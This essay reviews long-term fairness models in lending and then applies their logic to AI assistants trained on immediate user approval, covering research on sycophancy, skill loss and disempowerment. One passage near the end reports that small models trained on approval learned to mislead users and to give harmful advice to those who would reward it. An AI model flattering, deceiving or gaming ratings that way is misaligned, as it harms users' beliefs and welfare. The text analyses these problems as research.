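Fairness rules look much better in the model of Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*. They describe each group by its average probability of repaying, $\mu$, and update it after each round by

$$\mu_{t+1} = \beta\,p_+\,\mu_+ + \nu\,(1-p_+).$$

The lender accepts a share $p_+$ of the group, and those people repay with average probability $\mu_+$. The factor $\beta$, slightly below 1, reflects the assumption that a default does more harm than a repayment does good. People who are refused credit pull the average towards $\nu$, a low value that represents life without it. In the main example, $\beta$ is 0.99 and $\nu$ is 0.2.

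Lending to someone whose chance of repaying is $x$ contributes $\beta x$ to the group's next average, while refusing them contributes $\nu$. A loan is therefore better for the group whenever $x$ exceeds $\nu/\beta$, which is about 20% in Williams and Kolter's example. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is below two in three. Someone with an even chance loses an expected 37.5 points by getting a loan in that simulation, but the same loan raises the group's average in Williams and Kolter's example. Over-lending is still possible in their example, but it starts at a much lower chance of repaying.

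Williams and Kolter proved that under any fairness rule in a class that includes demographic parity and equal opportunity, the two groups end up with the same average. The proof requires the interest rate to stay within an upper limit, which is 395% per loan in the example. Such a rule never sets a higher threshold for the poorer group than for the richer one. Within the relevant range, a lower threshold leads to a higher equilibrium, so the poorer group is always moving toward an equilibrium at least as high as the richer group's. The two averages must eventually meet, and from then on the rule treats the groups identically.

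This argument assumes that both groups respond to loans and refusals in the same way and differ only in where they start. Zhang and colleagues let the responses differ, so the disadvantaged group in their model can stay behind forever, even under a fairness rule. Except in trivial cases, the groups in Williams and Kolter's model also never converge, even under a fair rule, if the lender ranks people less accurately in one group than in the other.

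A lender that plans ahead is not necessarily better for a poor group. The short-sighted lender in this model uses one fixed threshold, so both groups reach the same equilibrium without any fairness rule. A lender that values future profit may accept early losses to build a group of reliable customers, but it gives up on a group that would take too long to repay the investment. In one example, groups that start with an average repayment probability of at least 0.76 rise to 0.976, and groups that start lower end at 0.617.

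Williams and Kolter also ran the model on the 2003 credit data. Under the unconstrained lender, the Black group stagnated while the white group prospered. Equal opportunity improved both groups. A single threshold for everyone made the groups converge but left both worse off. Demographic parity first lowered the white group's average and later raised both groups above where they had started, so whether it appears to harm or benefit the white group depends on the length of the evaluation.

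### Many rounds with costly defaults

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google simulated many rounds of lending, keeping Liu and colleagues' assumption that defaults lower credit scores. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) reports that a lender bound by equal opportunity sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximizing lender would have, and lent the group too much. The group's average credit fell, and the gap between groups became wider than under the profit-maximizing lender. Liu and colleagues had found no such harm from equal opportunity in their single-round simulation.

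The disadvantaged group also received many more loans under equal opportunity. Srinivasan accepts that this could count as an improvement if access to credit is the measure of welfare. So researchers still have to define welfare, even when they run a longer simulation.

Equal treatment in every round may not produce equal treatment overall either. Suppose a lender accepts the same share of applicants who would repay from groups A and B each year, 80% in the first year and 40% in the second. Group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 50 in the second, while group B has 50 and then 100. Over the two years, the lender accepts 100 of A's 150 (67%) but only 80 of B's 150 (53%). Srinivasan points out that this is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data does not hold in the whole.

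### Equal decisions and equal wealth

In the *Eutopia* simulator, which Palit and colleagues built in 2026, lending decisions also affect who applies. The simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth drawn from an American income dataset. Groups apply more often when they are wealthier and when the lender has recently approved more of their members. Palit and colleagues trained simulated lenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different decisions and adjusts towards those that bring more reward.

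One lender's objective was profit minus a penalty for any difference in approval rates between creditworthy men and creditworthy women. The lender soon met this version of equal opportunity. The penalty then had no effect, and the lender behaved like one that sought only profit. Men started wealthier, applied more and received four times as many loans per person as women. Under three versions of the equal-opportunity objective, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying, so the equal treatment of applicants covered fewer and fewer women.

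Another lender paid a penalty for the difference in average wealth, which it could not satisfy early and then ignore.

| Objective | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit with equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit with equal wealth | 4.91 | 46.5 | 1.05 |

The equal-wealth lender nearly closed the gap while earning about two-thirds of the maximum profit, and almost everyone received a loan at some point. This result depended on the training method as well as the objective. These lenders used a method that accounts for how the population reacts to the lending policy. With a standard method that ignores this reaction, the equal-wealth lender earned only 0.37 million, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

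Palit and colleagues say their equal-opportunity result reproduces the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues described, but the mechanism is different. In Eutopia, a default costs the borrower nothing, so over-lending can't do harm, and an objective that rewards borrowers' wealth gives the lender no reason to refuse anyone for their own good. The equal-opportunity lender also left about the same gap as the profit-seeking one, so the rule mainly failed to help. Much of the disagreement between the models comes from their different assumptions about refusal and default.

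| Model | Effect of refusal | Effect of default | Result of a fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None | Lowers the score | Can lower the group's average |
| Srinivasan | None | Lowers the score | Equal opportunity widened the gap but gave more loans |
| Zhang and colleagues, leg-up case | Worse prospects than after a loan | Prospects still at least as good as after a refusal | Narrows the gap if groups differ only in their responses |
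| Williams and Kolter | Pulls the group towards a low level | Lowers the group's average | Groups converge |
| Palit and colleagues | No loss of wealth, but fewer applications later | None | Equal opportunity left the gap, equal wealth nearly closed it |

Applicants who give up can also distort the statistics. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate people who leave the system after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how it treats their peers. If the people with the worst experiences leave, a lender's record can look fairer only because they no longer appear in it.

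### What fairness costs the lender over time

A fairness rule that costs a lender a lot in one round may cost it much less over many rounds. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines fairness as a limit on the difference between two groups' average scores. It proves that meeting a strict limit in a single round can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, simple policies that invest in raising scores keep the cost low. In the earlier example with two groups, the people who repay with probability 0.7 would be candidates for such investment, because lending to them loses the bank money at first but may eventually become profitable.

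Valdrighi and colleagues tested a related result on the 2003 credit data. They assumed that a refusal lowers an applicant's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 150, and they measured unfairness by the refusal rate of the worse-off group. When a repayment added 75 points, giving fairness a weight below about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 was a mistake. After scores changed, some fairer policy would have been better for the lender or the worse-off group and no worse for the other. The smallest weight that avoided this mistake lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the threshold for white applicants unchanged. When a repayment added 150 points, the threshold for Black applicants fell to about 550.

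The advantage disappeared when Valdrighi and colleagues defined fairness as equal refusal rates, which a lender can partly achieve by refusing more white applicants. Ignoring fairness then gave the lender its best result. They examined only one round after deployment, so their finding doesn't show where the groups would end up.

### What the lender never observes

All these models assume that someone can tell whether a rule is working. But a real lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a lender checking equal opportunity only among its own customers will always measure zero disparity between the groups, whatever the true disparity, because it accepted 100% of the future repayers it is counting.

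In a simulated lending market, researchers tested two algorithms designed for long-term fairness and one designed to obey constraints in general. All three measured fairness only among accepted applicants. They ended with acceptance rates for applicants who would repay that differed between the groups by 30 to 41 percentage points, compared with 38 points for an algorithm that ignored fairness. The researchers' own method, SELLF, predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid and gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them. It also rewards the lender for accepting a wider range of applicants, which provides better evidence for these predictions. SELLF reduced the difference to 3 points but earned only about 39% as much as the algorithm that ignored fairness. In a simulation of school admissions, no method reduced the difference to the researchers' target of 5 points.

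The theory behind SELLF requires that every applicant have some chance of acceptance. If defaults hurt borrowers, the lender must then make some harmful loans in order to learn. A version that always refused the least promising applicants still did well in the lending simulation, so the full requirement may not be necessary in practice.

*Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues, 2023) examined standard methods for reducing bias in machine learning, again with loan repayment as the example. Most of the adjusted models left members of the disadvantaged group worse off than the unadjusted ones did. A method that improves a fairness score when a decision is made therefore needs a separate check on its later effects.

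Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) built such a check into training in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*. Their algorithm, ELF, needs records of past decisions and a measurement of what happened to each person afterwards, such as a change in savings or credit score, but it does not need a formula for how loans affect people. It predicts the effect of a new rule by reweighting the old records. If the old rule approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the new rule would approve them 60% of the time, each recorded approval of such an applicant counts three times and each refusal counts half.

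The user sets a limit on delayed harm and a tolerated chance of error, for example 5%. ELF uses part of the data to choose a candidate rule and the rest to test it. It returns the rule only if the test gives enough confidence that the limit holds, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The probability of returning a rule that breaks the limit stays below the chosen tolerance. But the guarantee covers only the delay measured in the data, and it can fail if the population changes. It also requires that the old lender made some decisions of the kind the new rule would make.

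### Evidence from real borrowers

Few lenders have records that could show which model is right. Palit and colleagues explain that ordinary credit datasets are snapshots taken under one acceptance rule, with no repeated interactions. Testing a rule that might harm a protected group would raise ethical and legal objections. The theorems above are about stylized models, and the numerical results come from simulations, even where the starting populations are real. Nobody in this literature has applied competing fairness rules to real applicants and followed the groups over many rounds. Williams and Kolter say they do not claim their model fits any particular dataset.

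However, economists have studied what happens to real people who only just receive credit. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports an experiment with a South African lender that charged about 200% a year. The lender randomly approved some applicants it would normally have narrowly rejected. Over the following six to twelve months, those applicants did better on average than the ones it still refused, including in employment and food consumption. Refusal harmed these people, contrary to the simplest version of Liu and colleagues' model.

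Skiba and Tobacman (2019) found the opposite in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?* They compared first-time applicants just above and just below the cut-off score of an American payday lender, which made small, short-term and very expensive loans. Approval roughly doubled the rate of personal bankruptcy. Liu and colleagues assume this kind of harm to marginal borrowers, but it is missing from Eutopia. Both studies concern high-cost loans, and neither tested a fairness rule or compared outcomes for two groups over successive rounds. But because their results conflict, a lender can't rely on either assumption and would have to measure how its own marginal loans affect borrowers before predicting what a fairness rule will do.

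## Does the same reasoning apply to AI assistants?

Part of the reasoning about lending applies to AI assistants. An assistant can give help that scores well immediately but leaves the person worse off later, and it may do so hundreds of times with the same person. Borrowers have some protection because a bank loses money when they default, which keeps a profit-seeking bank away from the most harmful loans. An assistant's users lack that protection, since a developer that trains for approval may lose nothing when advice turns out badly. The comparison is only an analogy, because Liu and colleagues proved their results for institutions that select people by a score, and an assistant does not fit all of their assumptions.

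### The lending model applied to an assistant

| Lending | Assistant |
|---|---|
| The bank grants a loan | The assistant does the task or agrees with the user |
| The bank refuses | The assistant coaches, questions or disagrees |
| Credit score | A skill, a belief, a relationship or a habit |
| Repayment or default | The help turns out well or badly for the user |
| Fairness criterion | Immediate approval |

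Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend and asks whether they were right. Agreeing corresponds to granting the loan, and questioning the user's account to refusing it. The friendship is part of the user's state, and it may suffer if the user accepts the agreement without question and never apologizes. In the programming exercise, the finished code corresponds to the loan and the student's skill to the score.

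Liu and colleagues also describe an advertising agency, which resembles an assistant more closely than a bank does. The agency earns money from clicks, which, like ratings, arrive at once. People who see an advertisement that doesn't interest them may become less interested in the product, which matters if the product is education or a job. Liu and colleagues expect such an agency to do harm by showing too few advertisements, because it would target people who are already keen and neglect groups with less interest on average. An assistant can answer everyone at little extra cost, so it is more likely to do harm by giving too much help.

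The outcome curve can also have a different shape. A bank lends first to the people who gain most, so the curve rises before it falls. Suppose 100 users ask for finished work, and 40 would gain a point of ability from it while 60 would lose a point. An assistant that served the 40 first would raise the average by 0.4 points, and the average would end at −0.2 once it had served everyone. But if the other 60 give higher ratings, an assistant that followed approval would serve them first, and the average would fall to −0.6 before recovering to −0.2. A cap on loans would work for the bank, but a cap on help could stop this assistant when the average is lowest.

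### Approval is the objective itself

A fairness criterion in lending constrains a bank whose goal is profit. If the criterion harms borrowers, a regulator can relax it, and the bank moves back towards its unconstrained rule, which does no active harm in the lending model.

Approval has a different role in training on human ratings, because the training maximizes it. Giving approval less weight leaves the model closer to its starting point, which is not known to be harmless and was not designed to promote users' later welfare either. To protect users, a developer therefore has to add something to the objective, such as a forecast of later outcomes, rather than just remove a constraint.

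The pressure to win approval also lasts longer than the pressure to meet demographic parity. Once a bank's lending rates are equal across groups, parity requires no further change. The pressure for approval continues because one answer can nearly always earn a slightly higher predicted rating than another.

### Nothing corresponds to the bank's loss

In the lending model, the bank's expected profit rises with the chance $\rho$ that the borrower repays. Now let $\rho$ be the chance that a piece of advice turns out well. If users rate the advice before they know the result, and can't tell good advice from bad by reading it, the developer receives the same approval $a$ in both cases:

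$$u = a\,\rho + a\,(1-\rho) = a.$$

The developer's payoff no longer depends on the chance of success, $\rho$, but the user's expected change is still $c_+\rho + c_-(1-\rho)$. With the credit-score figures of +75 and −150, advice that works less than two times in three does harm on average. Without a fairness rule, the bank in the earlier example refused everyone whose chance of repaying was below 0.8, so it never made a loan that would harm the borrower on average. An assistant trained only on $a$ would have no reason to withhold advice that had a 0.6 chance of working, or even a 0.1 chance.

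This case is extreme because users can often recognize poor advice. For example, a traveller can see that an itinerary has them in two cities at once. When users can recognize poor advice, approval rises with $\rho$, which gives the assistant some of the discipline that a bank has. The amount depends on how much of the later outcome users can foresee when they give the rating.

Lending has another safeguard that assistants lack, because the bank and the borrowers as a group agree on who should get the first loans. A student using an assistant, by contrast, may prefer the answer that teaches them less.

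### An example with 20 tasks

To illustrate that conflict with invented numbers, suppose a user with an ability of 50 out of 100 brings 20 tasks to an assistant, which can either finish each task or coach the user through it.

| | Finishing the work | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Approval per task | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Change in unaided ability per task | −1 | +2 |
| Total approval | 18 | 14 |
| Final ability | 30 | 90 |

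Training on approval favours finishing every task. Whether this is bad for the user depends on how much weight we give to the user's own ability. If we express ability as a fraction of 100 and give it weight $w$, finishing is worth $18 + 0.3w$ in total and coaching is worth $14 + 0.9w$. Coaching is better only if $0.6w$ exceeds 4, so $w$ must be greater than about 6.7.

One can interpret $w$ as the number of later tasks, such as exam questions, that the user must do alone. This assumes that the user's chance of success on each task is their ability divided by 100, and that a success is worth as much as one full unit of approval. Coaching is then better if there are at least seven such tasks. If help is always available and works equally well for everyone, the number is zero and the assistant was right to finish the work, just as few people regret no longer being able to do long division quickly.

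A user's own ability can matter even when help is always available, because they may need it to notice mistakes in the assistant's work. They may also value being able to do something themselves. Either reason makes $w$ positive, but not necessarily greater than 6.7.

The threshold is the same for one task as for 20. Coaching the user through a task lowers approval by 0.2 units and leaves the user 3 points better off than finishing it for them, so repetition increases both differences without changing which option scores higher. In this example, the training goes wrong because the rating of even a single task omits the change in ability, not because the training fails to plan over many conversations. Real learning is less regular, and it may be best to coach users until they are competent and finish tasks for them after that.

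### When someone else chooses how much help to use

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, give a more realistic model of the same trade-off. A worker with skill $S$ hands a share $u$ of the work to an AI tool and produces

$$(1-u)\,S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u.$$

Here $\alpha$ is what the tool contributes regardless of who uses it, $\beta$ measures how much its contribution depends on the worker's skill, and $\gamma$ represents diminishing returns to delegation. Skill grows with practice and fades without it. In the long run, skill settles at $1-u$ times the worker's potential, so someone who delegates half the work ends up with half the skill they could have had.

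Suppose the worker's potential, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ all equal 1, and skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year. A worker who discounts the future at 10% a year should delegate 12.5% of the work. Output rises at once from 1 to 1.11, but falls to 0.98 as skill fades. The choice is still sensible because the early gains outweigh the small permanent loss. The discounted value of all output is 10.16, compared with 10 without the tool.

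Now suppose a manager with a three-year horizon decides instead. The manager delegates 26% of the work, and the worker's total value, at the worker's own discount rate, falls to 9.97. The worker would have been better off without the tool, and Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. They prove that workers who choose for themselves never fall into it if they foresee the loss of skill and value skill only for the output it brings. The trap requires a difference between the person choosing and the person affected, such as a shorter horizon or a private value that the worker places on the skill and the firm ignores.

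Caosun and Aral write about managers, but an AI assistant trained on immediate approval resembles a manager who counts only current output. For such a manager, their model gives a delegation rate of 50% and a value to the worker of 8.75. The comparison is imperfect because users decide when to open an assistant and what to ask. But they have less control over whether it responds with an explanation or a finished product, and they may not foresee how that will affect their skill.

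The model also supports the view that losing a skill is sometimes acceptable. If $\alpha$ is 3 instead of 1, the best policy is to delegate everything. Skill falls to zero, but output doubles. Caosun and Aral suggest that data entry and routine correspondence fit this case, while adopting AI for entry-level financial analysis leaves people worse off in the long run.

Early gains are a poor guide to long-term outcomes in other models too. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), skill and reliance influence each other, and AI help can raise performance at first but later leave it lower than it would have been without AI. Small differences in initial skill can lead to very different results. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) shows that better assistance can lower average welfare by moving more people into a low-skill state, even though the assistance is useful at any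 given level of skill. Both results are proofs about simplified workers, so they show that the harm is possible but not how common it is.

### The case against training for the moment

Denton and colleagues use the term *alignment myopia* for the general problem of focusing narrowly on immediate preferences and giving too little attention to later consequences. They argue that an assistant's benefits tend to appear during the conversation, where ratings can capture them, while many of the harms build up outside it. They describe this contrast in four areas of life.

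- In thinking and learning, an assistant saves effort, but people may lose practice in recall, criticism and judgment.
- In relationships, it offers advice and company, but constant affirmation may make other people seem more difficult.
- In emotional life, it gives quick relief, but people may become dependent on it.
- In identity and agency, it builds confidence, but people may come to trust their own judgment less.

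Small individual changes can also add up. For example, if people learn less because answers are always available, they may contribute less to the knowledge that others draw on.

Denton and colleagues accept that some long-term effects may be good, citing evidence that companion systems can reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate social network, and that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can help someone hold it. They also don't treat training as the only cause of harm. Much of their evidence concerns the effects of using AI in general, so it better supports the claim that heavy use can be harmful than the claim that training on approval is responsible. A system trained differently could also do a student's homework. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) links the harm to training more directly, describing the loss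 of skill as a form of misalignment in systems optimized for immediate helpfulness.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a narrower argument about personal advice. People trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things. A rater who compares two answers in a single session tends to reward the more soothing one, and a model can learn from this to treat sympathy for a person as agreement with their account of events. For example, they describe a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. It is reasonable to reply once that the other person is probably just busy, but repeating that reply over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Raters who judge each answer on its own would not penalize this.

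They argue that business incentives add to the problem, since companies that charge by use or want to retain customers benefit from continued conversation. They propose an optional mode designed for long-term well-being. They accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding, summarizing and finding information, where people can judge success at once. This concession seems too broad, because the user's purpose matters more than the type of task. The student with the programming exercise asked for working code and could easily check it, but still lost the practice.

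### Student ratings and later grades

Critics of both arguments can reply that people usually approve of what benefits them. People know a good deal about their own lives and tend to give poor ratings to wrong or useless answers. Teaching is a good test of this reply because universities have long collected student ratings and can see how the same students do later.

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so good students can't choose good teachers. Everyone in a course takes the same exams, and in mathematics each professor marks one question for all students. Students must take the follow-on courses even if they do badly in the first one. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each introductory calculus professor raised grades in calculus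 and in the later courses that depend on it.

Professors' student ratings had a correlation of +0.36 with their effect on grades in the same course and −0.31 with their effect on later grades. In calculus, the professor who ranked last for later grades ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for grades in the course. Senior professors did worse than junior lecturers on grades in the same course but better on later grades. Professors saw the exam in advance, so one possible explanation is that some taught closely to it while others aimed for a broader understanding.

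The effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average, by either measure, changed grades by about 5% of a standard deviation. It is also less certain that the professors who raised immediate grades were the same ones who lowered later grades, because the estimated covariance between the two effects was negative but not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the study, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West reached the milder conclusion that student ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement across all of them, which suggests no relationship rather than a reversed one. Research on schools that they cite also found that gains from a good teacher fade, with between 20% and 50% lasting into the next year, but did not find that they turn into losses.

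*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar result to the calculus study at a second university, Bocconi in Italy. It used random assignment and measured teachers by their students' performance in later courses. Teachers who did well on this measure tended to get lower ratings. The differences between teachers were larger than in the calculus study. An earlier version of the paper put the gap between the best and worst teachers at about 43% of a standard deviation in later performance.

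These studies show that people can rate a service honestly and still prefer the provider who benefits them less later. They don't show that this is usual, and unlike people using an assistant, calculus students can't choose how much work their course demands. Caosun and Aral cite a related year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first with AI support while their expert judgment gradually declined.

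### Do users prefer the assistant that serves them better?

Direct evidence on assistants is more favourable to approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it.

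The chatbot still did more good than harm. On questions with a correct answer, people who used it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had no chatbot. The conversations also brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that they would push people further in the direction they already favoured. The chatbot probably helped because even a one-sided adviser mentions things that people have overlooked.

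A version instructed to be more supportive lost most of this benefit. Users also rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, so in this experiment they slightly preferred the version that helped them more. However, the more supportive version made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary one did, while it tended to reduce their errors by less.

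Making an assistant more candid, however, does lower users' approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, one told to put accuracy first, and two sycophantic ones. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. About 400 people then each used one of the four to discuss policy questions or improve their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated neither sycophantic version above the ordinary one.

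Together, the two experiments suggest that approval peaks near the level of sycophancy that ordinary models already have. If so, ratings discourage developers from either increasing sycophancy or removing it. It is less clear whether removing it would help users. In Naveed and Fain's study, people who worked with the accurate version did not write detectably better emails.

The subject of the conversation probably also matters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a clear preference for unconditional validation. In its research on personal conflicts, people who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to one designed to avoid sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison doesn't show how either group would have behaved without AI. They also accept that sycophancy may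 do more harm when a person's identity or self-image is at stake than in choices about money. Their own experiment measured decisions minutes after a short chat, so it can't rule out harm that takes months to develop.

### Would dissatisfied users leave?

A second objection is that developers do lose money when their assistants give bad advice, because users will cancel their subscriptions if the advice keeps turning out badly.

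The earlier formula shows what this requires. Suppose the developer still earns $a$ in approval when it gives advice, but loses $L$ if the advice fails and the user leaves because of it, which happens after a share $d$ of failures. Its expected gain is

$$u = a - (1-\rho)\,d\,L.$$

To deter advice that works less than two times in three, $dL$ must be at least $3a$. If one failure in ten drives a user away, losing that user must matter as much to the developer as 30 approving ratings, which is plausible for a regular customer. If one failure in a thousand does so, the loss must matter as much as 3,000 ratings. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on whether users notice a bad outcome and trace it to the assistant. Departures must also affect how the developer trains the model, not just the developer's revenue.

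This discipline seems to work for obvious flattery, as the quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies and found that all of them favoured whatever the user was leaning towards. They found no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. But users don't always ask for the same change. Anderson and colleagues note that people complained when an assistant was too affirming, and again when its replacement seemed cold.

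Loss of skill is harder to notice, and it may keep users from leaving. A borrower who defaults becomes a worse customer for the bank, whereas the user in the 20-task example who ends with an ability of 30 needs the assistant more than the one who ends with 90. In Caosun and Aral's model, when the tool substitutes for skill, less skilled workers use it more, lose more skill and then use it even more. A company that tracked only retention could mistake this dependence for satisfaction.

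Denton and colleagues draw a similar lesson from recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. Companies first optimized these systems for clicks, then recognized the problem and turned to longer-term value. But they mostly measured that value by whether people kept coming back, which can miss compulsive use or even encourage it.

Warning users about sycophancy reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models perfectly rational users who know that a chatbot may be choosing what to tell them in order to agree with them. These users come to believe something false much less often than unsuspecting users do, but some still do. They quickly detect a very sycophantic chatbot and stop trusting it, so a milder one can be harder to guard against.

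### Training on more than ratings

The third objection is that the argument describes an outdated method, since developers no longer rely on ratings alone. They also reward answers for being correct, which a program can sometimes check, and for following written rules.

This objection weakens the claim that approval is the whole objective. A separate reward for accuracy gives an assistant a reason to correct a user who would rather hear agreement. But most of these additional signals, like approval, are available immediately. A program that tests a student's code gives working code full marks, whoever wrote it and whatever the student learned. Carrell and West's results show the same weakness in human teaching. Their immediate measures of teaching included performance on a common exam as well as popularity, and professors who raised exam performance did not reliably improve later grades.

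Written principles can go further because they can mention later effects directly, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude does. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow explicit principles, reduces the dependence on ratings, but they object that such methods still generally evaluate one output at a time. A judge who sees only the student's request and the code must guess whether the student wanted to learn. The judge could apply the same principle with much better information after learning that the student had said in the first conversation that they were preparing for an exam, then asked for 20 solutions in a row.

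## What do models learn when they are trained on immediate approval?

In experiments, small language models trained on immediate approval learned to make users expect good results, even when that meant giving false information. In one set of simulations, they also learned to give harmful advice only to the users who would reward it. The evidence about large assistants in everyday use is weaker. It suggests that users often approve of conversations that put them at risk, and that thumbs-up data probably helped make one widely used model more sycophantic.

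### What real users reward

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for risky help in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about the world are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. An assistant creates this risk if it confirms a user's belief in a government plot, judges whether a user's partner is a bad person, or writes all of a user's messages to a romantic interest.

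This definition covers only some kinds of delayed harm. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, and the student who pastes in a programming exercise usually would not be either.

To find these conversations, a small model first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical exchanges. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard for a four-level scale.

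Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some conversations also showed signs that users had adopted a false belief (0.048%) or acted against their own values (0.018%). These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

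To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. But the share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted or made a judgment against their own values.

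A likely reason for the difference is that most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when they gave their rating, while many who had acted against their values had already realized it. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote, then came back to say it didn't sound like them. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since the researchers identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret. Still, the pattern suggests that a rating can reflect harm only after the user has discovered it.

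The data do not show that users prefer the riskier of two answers, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a message drafted for an ex-partner may just think it is well written.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model that developers use in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose the best from larger and larger sets, which imitates stronger training. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed, so the preference model did not encourage disempowerment, as raw thumbs-up data might, or discourage it. The model that graded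 the answers for disempowerment was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

### The same answers under two different goals

A more direct way to compare immediate approval with a longer-term goal is to show people pairs of answers and vary what they are asked about them. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, did this with answers to personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or how to interpret a friend's text message. They call an answer *oracular* if it supplies the interpretation, decision or wording itself. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, an oracular answer might say yes, while a less oracular one might describe what PhD programmes involve or help the person think it through.

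The researchers trained four small open models to give less oracular answers. They then showed each of 198 people ten pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the retrained model. In half of the experiment, they asked which answer people preferred, and people chose the less oracular one 46% of the time. In the other half, they asked people to choose as if they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, and people chose the less oracular one 53% of the time.

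Both results differ from an even split by more than chance would easily explain, but the change is only seven percentage points. Even people told to value their own reasoning chose the more directive answer almost half the time. The experiment also gave participants their long-term goal, and nobody followed them to see which answers served them better. The experiment shows that people's choices depend on what they are asked to judge, and that a developer who collects only immediate preferences would train a model slightly towards more directive answers.

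An automated reward model showed a similar tendency. The models that became least oracular lost the most points for quality, partly because they asked more clarifying questions. Further training on those scores would tend to make the models more oracular again.

In another part of the research, 52 people donated their chat histories and saw an analysis of how they used AI. Afterwards, 24 said they wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to decide, 22 leaned towards help with deciding, and six leaned towards being told. Only 12 had correctly identified their most frequent use before seeing the analysis. If people misjudge how they use an assistant overall, they are unlikely to correct for that mistake when they rate a single answer.

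An assistant's behaviour can also change what people ask for. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people each used a chatbot that always affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Requests for the chatbot to interpret, judge, decide or write on the user's behalf made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming version and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. Approval data from an assistant that takes sides would therefore come from users who had begun to make more of these requests.

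### Why ratings reward high expectations

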